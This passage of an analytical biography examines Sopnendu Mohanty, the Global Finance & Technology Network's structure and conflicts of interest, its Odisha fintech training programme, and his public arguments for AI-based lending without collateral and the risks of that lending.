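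GFTN's descriptions of itself vary with this structure. GFTN's *Our Manifesto* calls it a not-for-profit that is "independent and neutral". Its biography of Mohanty calls it "a global advisory and investment firm" that he co-founded, without mentioning its not-for-profit status. GFTN's *Bridging Innovation, Regulation, and Capital to Shape the Future of Finance* is the most precise, saying that MAS set it up "with a not-for-profit holding company". The parent therefore cannot distribute profits to owners, but its subsidiaries can make them.

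At the launch, Menon said that the forums, advice and digital services would work on a capped-profit basis, while the investment arm would have a different legal structure and run commercially. According to Lim's report, he did not say what the cap was. He expected GFTN to lose money at first and to support itself within three to five years. MAS would put no money into the investment fund, which would raise it from outside investors around the world. "MAS is a central bank, it does not invest in start-ups", he said. He mentioned financial projections for the group, but Lim gives no figures, and it is unclear who is covering the early losses.

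Menon first described the fund as one for early and later-stage companies with a social or environmental purpose. In November 2025 GFTN Capital announced a US$200 million fund with SBI Holdings, a Japanese financial group unrelated to the State Bank of India. According to Disruption Banking's *GFTN Capital, in Partnership with SBI Holdings, will debut $200 Million Fund* (2025), it will back growth-stage fintech businesses worldwide, including firms working on AI, digital assets and cybersecurity. This sounds more like an ordinary venture fund, although GFTN still says elsewhere that its investments will have social impact. Neil Parekh, one of GFTN's two deputy chairmen, said in Outlook Business' *Correction in Frothy Fintech Valuations Is Good In The Long Term* (2026) that GFTN had talked to almost 30 possible partners and that it and SBI were equal partners in the fund.

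GFTN (2024) announced a board of eight. Menon, Mohanty and the other deputy chairman, Leong Sing Chiong, all came from MAS, where Leong was still a deputy managing director. Parekh was a nominated member of Singapore's parliament and chaired the Asian business of the investment firm Tikehau Capital. The other four were a lawyer, a professor, an insurance executive and the head of the company ProsperCap. A separate advisory board included former governors of the central banks of Kenya and Thailand, Rwanda's technology minister, and Eric Jing, chairman of the Chinese payments company Ant Group.

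### Odisha

GFTN's largest documented project is in Odisha, Mohanty's home state in India. The state government and GFTN agreed to create a fintech hub in Bhubaneswar, the state capital, when Tharman, by then Singapore's president, visited in January 2025. Fintech News Singapore reported that the hub would focus on insurance technology, to support India's goal of insuring everyone by 2047. According to a press clipping on the website of NTU, a Singapore university, the agreement also provided for venture capital funds and networks of private investors.

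Mohanty was still at MAS when the two sides signed, but he had already been named GFTN's next chief executive. Asked why GFTN had chosen Odisha, Parekh cited the president's visit and the state's own push to train its students. He did not mention that Mohanty, the Group CEO, was from Odisha. That connection probably played some part, but there is no evidence that it was the deciding factor.

GFTN's *Case Study* describes its work for the state. GFTN helped write a plan for the sector, now called BharatNetra, and design a centre that supports start-ups. With the National University of Singapore, it developed a five-month certificate in financial and insurance technology. It also helped plan a "global capability centre", an office where multinational companies do technology and support work more cheaply than at home. The case study does not give GFTN's fee.

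The course has progressed further than the other parts. It ran from 22 September 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Sambad English's *Odisha launches FinTech InsurTech training under BharatNetra initiative*. Students took online modules, spent two weeks on campus in Bhubaneswar and worked on projects. More than 2,000 people applied. GFTN says 375 students started, while the state says "more than 300". GFTN's *Black Swan Summit India 2026 Convenes in Bhubaneswar* (2026) reports 195 graduates, so between half and two-thirds of the students who started finished the course.

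Sources differ on how many of the first batch of students found work. When GFTN opened its first Indian office, in Bhubaneswar, in June 2026, Sethy (2026) reported in *Singapore-Based GFTN Launches India Office in Bhubaneswar* that over 100 of them had found placements and 25 had earned internships in Japan and Singapore. At about the same time, GFTN's *An Initiative by the Odisha Government* put the number with internships or job offers at just over 60. The smaller number already includes internships, so the two are hard to reconcile unless the state counted more loosely or later. Even 60 out of 195 is a respectable start for a new course. But neither source separates permanent jobs from internships, and GFTN's site gives only one example of a full-time job, an analyst's post at Vayana, a company that had signed a partnership agreement under the same programme.

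Other parts of the programme are less advanced, as the following figures from the state and GFTN show.

| | Reported by November 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 195 graduates from the first course; a second cohort has also taken it | 7,000 students over five years |
| Jobs | Over 60 internships and job offers, or over 100 placements | Up to 1,500 jobs through the capability centre and related growth |
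| Start-ups | 25 companies in a four-month programme from March 2026 | An accelerator for more mature companies, planned for June 2026 |
| Multinationals | Several firms in "advanced discussions" | Offices in Bhubaneswar |
| Capital | No amount reported as invested | Over $100 million within three years |

To reach 7,000 students in five years, the course would have to take 1,400 a year, about seven times the number who graduated from the first one. The capital target is further from being met. Mohanty described it to Business Today at a summit that the state and GFTN held in Bhubaneswar in February 2026. *Odisha's Fintech Corridor Could See Investments Of Over $100M+ Within 3 Yr* (Patil, 2026) lists GFTN, SBI and Ant International among the expected sources of money. The summit produced 14 agreements with companies and other partners, but such agreements usually commit the parties to little.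 Vishal Dev, the official in charge of the programme for the state, nevertheless said at the office opening that all its objectives had been achieved or nearly so, which can only be true if the objective was to start each part.

The programme was still running in November 2026, when 20 students from ten colleges in Odisha went to Singapore for a week that included the festival. Rout (2026) reported in *20 Odisha Students to Attend Singapore FinTech Festival 2026* that eight of them had won the second cohort's project competition with an AI tool that helps people budget and save.

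### Keeping interests apart

MAS licenses fintech firms. It also founded GFTN, which sells advice and intends to buy stakes in such firms. One of MAS's deputy managing directors joined GFTN's board, and Mohanty, who runs GFTN, still advises MAS.

If GFTN Capital bought into a payments company that needs a licence from MAS, Mohanty's employer would gain from the company's success while he was advising the MAS group he used to lead, which works on payments policy. He may have no say in licensing, but he could influence a rule that affects the company, or learn of it early. Even if he did neither, the company's rivals would have reason to worry.

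GFTN's work in Odisha raises a similar problem, though MAS is not involved. GFTN helped the state plan its policy for the sector, mentors start-ups there, and is one of the expected investors. An adviser with money in local start-ups has an interest in policies that suit them. Ant also has close ties to GFTN. Ant's chairman joined GFTN's advisory board, and its international arm is a partner in Odisha and a hoped-for source of capital.

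Some of this overlap is deliberate. Menon argued at the launch that new technology demands closer contact between the public and private sectors, and it is hard to see how GFTN could provide that contact without people who know both. Parekh told Outlook Business that the best fintech firms can choose their investors and would want GFTN for the advice of its leaders, mentioning the former central bank governors and a chairman who had led MAS for longer than anyone else. Their experience is real, but an investor that promotes it will find it hard to convince competitors that it isn't also offering their connections.

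There seems to be no published criticism of these arrangements. The safeguards on record are mostly financial. MAS puts no money into the fund, so it does not profit when one of the fund's companies succeeds. The fund's separate legal structure should protect the forums and the advisory work from its losses. Menon also said that GFTN would apply to MAS for a licence for the fund, which brings it under the same rules as other venture funds. However, MAS would then be supervising a fund whose parent it founded.

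Influence and information are harder to keep separate than money, because Mohanty is in charge of both the advice and the investments. The usual remedy is for people to recuse themselves from decisions in which they have an interest. Menon's launch speech, GFTN's launch announcement (2024) and its board announcement do not mention a recusal rule for Mohanty or Leong, or specify whether MAS pays Mohanty for his advice or shows him confidential material. MAS and GFTN may well have internal rules on these matters, but a firm competing with one of GFTN's investments could not check.

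## Honours, advisory posts and public statements on AI

### Advising Odisha, 2019

Mohanty faced questions about divided loyalties well before GFTN existed. The government of Odisha made him its adviser on digital and financial technology on 12 September 2019, while he was a full-time official at MAS. OrissaPOST reported that the state gave him the status of a minister of state, a junior ministerial rank in India.

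A member of the public, Jeremy Cho, sent a complaint to Singapore's prime minister and several other ministers, and MAS replied on 17 September. According to The Online Citizen (2019), a Singapore news site, MAS said that Odisha had asked Mohanty for advice on using fintech to improve financial inclusion, which means access to accounts, payments and credit for people and small firms that banks serve poorly. MAS said he would give this advice unpaid and in "his personal capacity", and that it saw no conflict with his job. It also denied that he was a minister of state or part of the Odisha government. The Indian reports could still be right about his status, since a government can give an adviser a minister's rank without making him a minister.

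Indian officials and MAS described the work differently. The Indian officials said he would collect feedback from people who used state schemes and pass suggestions to ministers. Fintech News Singapore, citing the Times of India, said he would also have a "key role" in preparing annual budgets. OrissaPOST's *No work; only pay & perks for advisors* (2019) reported that Odisha had recently appointed more than a dozen advisers, and that a note from the chief minister, Naveen Patnaik, told all of them to collect feedback. Opposition politicians said Patnaik was using the posts to placate unhappy members of his own party, which one of his ministers denied. The charge hardly fits Mohanty, an unpaid official living in Singapore. MAS's description is probably closer to what he did because it is specific to his field, though there seems to be no published account of his advice.

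Cho was not satisfied. He argued that the rank was itself a reward, and asked how a full-time official would find the time and whether he might favour Indian vendors. The lack of pay removes the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't settle these points. MAS also told Fintech News Singapore that the appointment could make fintech firms more aware of opportunities in the region. That is a sensible reason to allow the appointment, but it makes the claim that Mohanty was acting in a "personal capacity" less convincing, because finding opportunities for fintech firms was close to what MAS paid him to do.

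It is unclear when the role ended. Patnaik lost office in 2024, so GFTN's January 2025 agreement with Odisha was with a different government from the one that had appointed Mohanty.

### Boards and honours

Mohanty's other posts are harder to date.

| Body | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| A*STAR | Board member | Joined by early 2025; still on the board in October 2026 |
| Mojaloop Foundation | Adviser to the board | From 2021; end date, if any, unclear |
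| Asian Institute of Digital Finance, National University of Singapore | Co-chair of the steering committee | Unclear |

A*STAR gives no start date, but its page describes him as still at MAS, so he must have joined the board before leaving MAS. GFTN's *2026 Speakers* (2026), for a summit in Georgia that October, shows that he was still on it. The date for Mojaloop comes from the Sizzltek wiki, which cites a Forbes article of May 2021. According to the wiki, MAS was the first central bank to take a strategic role in the project. Mojaloop's own page still gives his old MAS title. The university post is the least certain of the three. It appears in The Org's *Sopnendu Mohanty*, a profile in a directory of company staff. The profile also lists him on the governing council of the SME Finance Forum and the advisory council of the Global Financial Literacy Excellence Center.

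Mohanty's best-documented honour is from 2016, when Institutional Investor ranked him 34th of 35 in its list of fintech's most powerful dealmakers. Most of the others were investors or advisers on deals, and he was the only central banker. His profile mainly covered MAS's S$225 million grant scheme and its rules for start-ups, so the ranking reflected his office's influence more than any deals of his own. The profile also mentioned his patent filings.

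A Milken Institute speaker biography lists the other award as "Market Reformer of the Year by IFL, Euromoney", without giving the year or the reason. "IFL" is probably a mistake for IFLR, the International Financial Law Review, and the award's name suggests that it was for changes to rules. Mohanty had received it by September 2019, when OdishaBytes' *Fintech Thought Leader Sopnendu Mohanty Is Odisha's Digital & Financial Technology Advisor* mentioned it in reporting his appointment.

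His profile on The Org also lists an honorary doctorate of letters from KISS, a university in Bhubaneswar, and fellowships from Murdoch University, the Singapore University of Social Sciences and Cambridge Judge Business School. None of the four institutions seems to have confirmed these honours, and the profile gives no dates.

### The FEAT principles

In November 2018, MAS published non-binding principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI and data analytics in finance. Under these principles, firms should not let a model put particular groups at a disadvantage without good reason, and should hold its decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human decisions. They should also give customers a way to appeal, and explain a decision if a customer asks.

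Mohanty ran MAS's fintech group at the time, but there is no evidence that he wrote the FEAT principles. His A*STAR and GFTN biographies credit him with many MAS projects, but not FEAT. FF News' *About Sopnendu Mohanty* lists a November 2023 MAS release on a risk framework for generative AI among the stories related to him. This is weak evidence that he was personally involved, because the list includes more than two dozen releases on all kinds of MAS and GFTN business.

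MAS has since moved from principles to procedures. Its Veritas initiative gives firms methods for checking an AI system against FEAT. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk under which a firm would keep an inventory of where it uses AI, rate each use by risk, and test and monitor the systems for as long as it runs them. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing this work. That month MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, presented a wider plan that also covered staff training, according to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore MAS Charts AI and Tokenisation Roadmap at FinTech Festival 2025*. The lawyers Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, expected regulators to pay still more attention to AI. Mohanty had left for GFTN before MAS proposed the guidelines and Chia presented his plan, though he may have influenced them somewhat as an adviser.

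### Lending without collateral

Mohanty's main argument about AI is that banks are using it for the wrong thing. At a Fortune conference in Singapore on 23 July 2025, he said they were still focused on productivity, such as being able to "fire hundreds of people" (Lim, 2025, *Banks should stop using AI to 'fire hundreds of people'*). He wanted them to use it to lend to people on low incomes instead. A bank normally asks a borrower to pledge an asset, which it can sell if the borrower doesn't repay, but poor people have little to pledge. He said AI could produce behavioural data good enough to "replace the need for collateral".

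He developed the argument a month later in an article for Fortune, *Why banks should leverage AI to serve more than the affluent* (Mohanty, 2025). He put the shortage of credit for small businesses in emerging markets at $5.2 trillion and said that start-ups in Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil were already making very small loans based on phone use and shop transactions.

He did not explain the method in detail. His examples, together with the usual practice in credit scoring, suggest that it would work like this:

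1. The lender collects records of how people behave. In Mohanty (2025), in *The Next Decade of Financial Transformation*, a keynote he gave in Istanbul in June, the examples vary by region. Indian start-ups use phone metadata, online shopping and digital payments, and African firms use mobile money and purchases of airtime. In Latin America, lenders to small farmers use satellite images, crop forecasts and weather models.
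2. It makes sure that the records belong to the person applying. Mohanty pointed to Aadhaar, the Indian system that offers every resident a unique ID number.
3. It trains a model on past borrowers, looking for patterns that distinguish those who repaid from those who did not.
4. The model estimates how likely a new applicant is to default. The lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate.
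5. The borrower's repayments become new data, and a good record can lead to a larger loan.

A simple calculation shows what a lender would gain. Suppose it needs to earn 5 per cent a year and gets nothing back from a borrower who defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, it has to charge a rate *r* such that (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1.05. Suppose also that half of its applicants have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and half have a 20 per cent chance. If the lender can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone 20 per cent. With a model that separates them perfectly, it can charge the safer half about 10.5 per cent, while the riskier half would have to pay about 31 per cent and might not get a loan at all.

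If the riskier borrowers could pledge something worth 80 per cent of the loan, their rate would fall to about 11 per cent. Good data can therefore replace collateral for people who turn out to be safe borrowers, but not for the rest, because a lender with only a prediction has nothing to sell when a borrower defaults. Many poor people are risky borrowers because their income is unsteady, and a better model would only make this clearer.

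Ride-hailing and shopping companies may be better placed to do this than banks. Lim notes that Grab, Sea and GoTo already use data from their main businesses to offer financial services to people banks serve poorly. A driver who earns through an app also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company behind it, which partly substitutes for collateral. Mohanty's call for "collaboration, not disruption" makes most sense here, with the platform supplying the data and the bank supplying the money.

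His contrast between cutting staff and lending to the poor is less convincing. A bank that pays a loan officer to assess a $50 loan will probably lose money on it, so small loans become worthwhile only when a machine does most of the assessment. His own proposal therefore depends partly on the automation he criticises banks for pursuing.

### Bias and debt

The main objection to this kind of lending is that it can treat people unfairly or leave them with debts they can't pay. Phone and shopping records may reveal a person's sex, income or neighbourhood even if the lender never asks. A model trained on past loans can then repeat past discrimination. People who rarely use a phone leave few records, so the poorest may be no better off.

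Mohanty accepts that AI in finance can be opaque and biased. He calls for rigorous bias testing, built-in human oversight and clear ways to appeal major decisions, and wants regulators to be able to understand the systems. These proposals are close to FEAT and are a reasonable answer on bias. However, reviewing an appeal over a very small loan could cost more than the loan earns, so lenders have an incentive to classify few decisions as major.

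Mohanty does not address over-lending in the Fortune article or the Istanbul keynote. The article discusses finding out whether people intend to repay, but a borrower can intend to repay and still be unable to. His safeguards do not help much either, because people appeal when a lender refuses them but seldom when it offers too much. Kenya, one of his examples, put digital lenders under its central bank's supervision in 2021 after complaints about high charges and abusive debt collection.

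In the keynote, Mohanty described how his son travelled to Thailand without insurance and bought a policy that the Grab app offered him at immigration. Mohanty told this as a success, though he added that such services raise new questions for regulators about data, consent and oversight. The same technique can be used to offer people loans when they are short of money. That is convenient for those who can afford the loan, but a lender that earns money from each loan has little reason to warn those who can't. Limits on total borrowing, or a duty to check that repayments are affordable, would address this more directly than bias testing.

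### Jobs and other risks

Mohanty discussed a wider range of risks in an interview that SMBC Group (2025), a Japanese banking group, published after GFTN's forum in Tokyo that March. Asked how MAS saw the dangers of generative AI, he began with opaque decisions, "particularly in regard to credit rating", a use of AI that he later recommended in Fortune. He also named disinformation, cyberattacks, threats to market stability, and synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals combine real and invented details to create a false customer. He supported FEAT and wanted rules that fit each country's circumstances and encourage innovation.

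In the same interview he said he expected the next big step to be agentic AI, systems that make decisions and act without constant instructions from a user. He thought these could create value "beyond human cognitive limits". He did not explain how people would oversee decisions they could not have worked out themselves, although five months later he called for human oversight, among other safeguards.

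He is most worried about jobs. At the July 2025 conference he called upskilling his "biggest priority" and warned that without it "we are heading to a massive economic disaster". At the summit in Bhubaneswar in February 2026, he said that AI and geopolitics had put nearly 40 per cent of existing skills at risk of becoming obsolete (GFTN, *Odisha Hosts Opening Day of Black Swan Summit India 2026*, 2026). He gave no source for the figure, but it resembles the World Economic Forum's 2025 estimate that 39 per cent of workers' skills would change or become outdated by 2030. His wording is stronger than that estimate, which includes skills that will change without becoming obsolete.

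His remedy was the Odisha programme. GFTN, which helps to run it, benefits if governments share his concern. AI may also take over much of the routine work done in the multinationals' offices that the state hopes to attract. The summit had a session on how to protect these offices from automation, but Mohanty's statement did not address the risk.

Mohanty told Benzinga that AI, along with digital tokens and quantum encryption, should lead to "more equitable financial services". By then GFTN had announced its fund with SBI to invest in companies that use some of these technologies.

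Mohanty seems to have publicly discussed only two AI risks beyond finance, jobs and disinformation. He appears to have made no public statement about people losing control of advanced AI, its use in weapons, or the possibility that it could cause a catastrophe.
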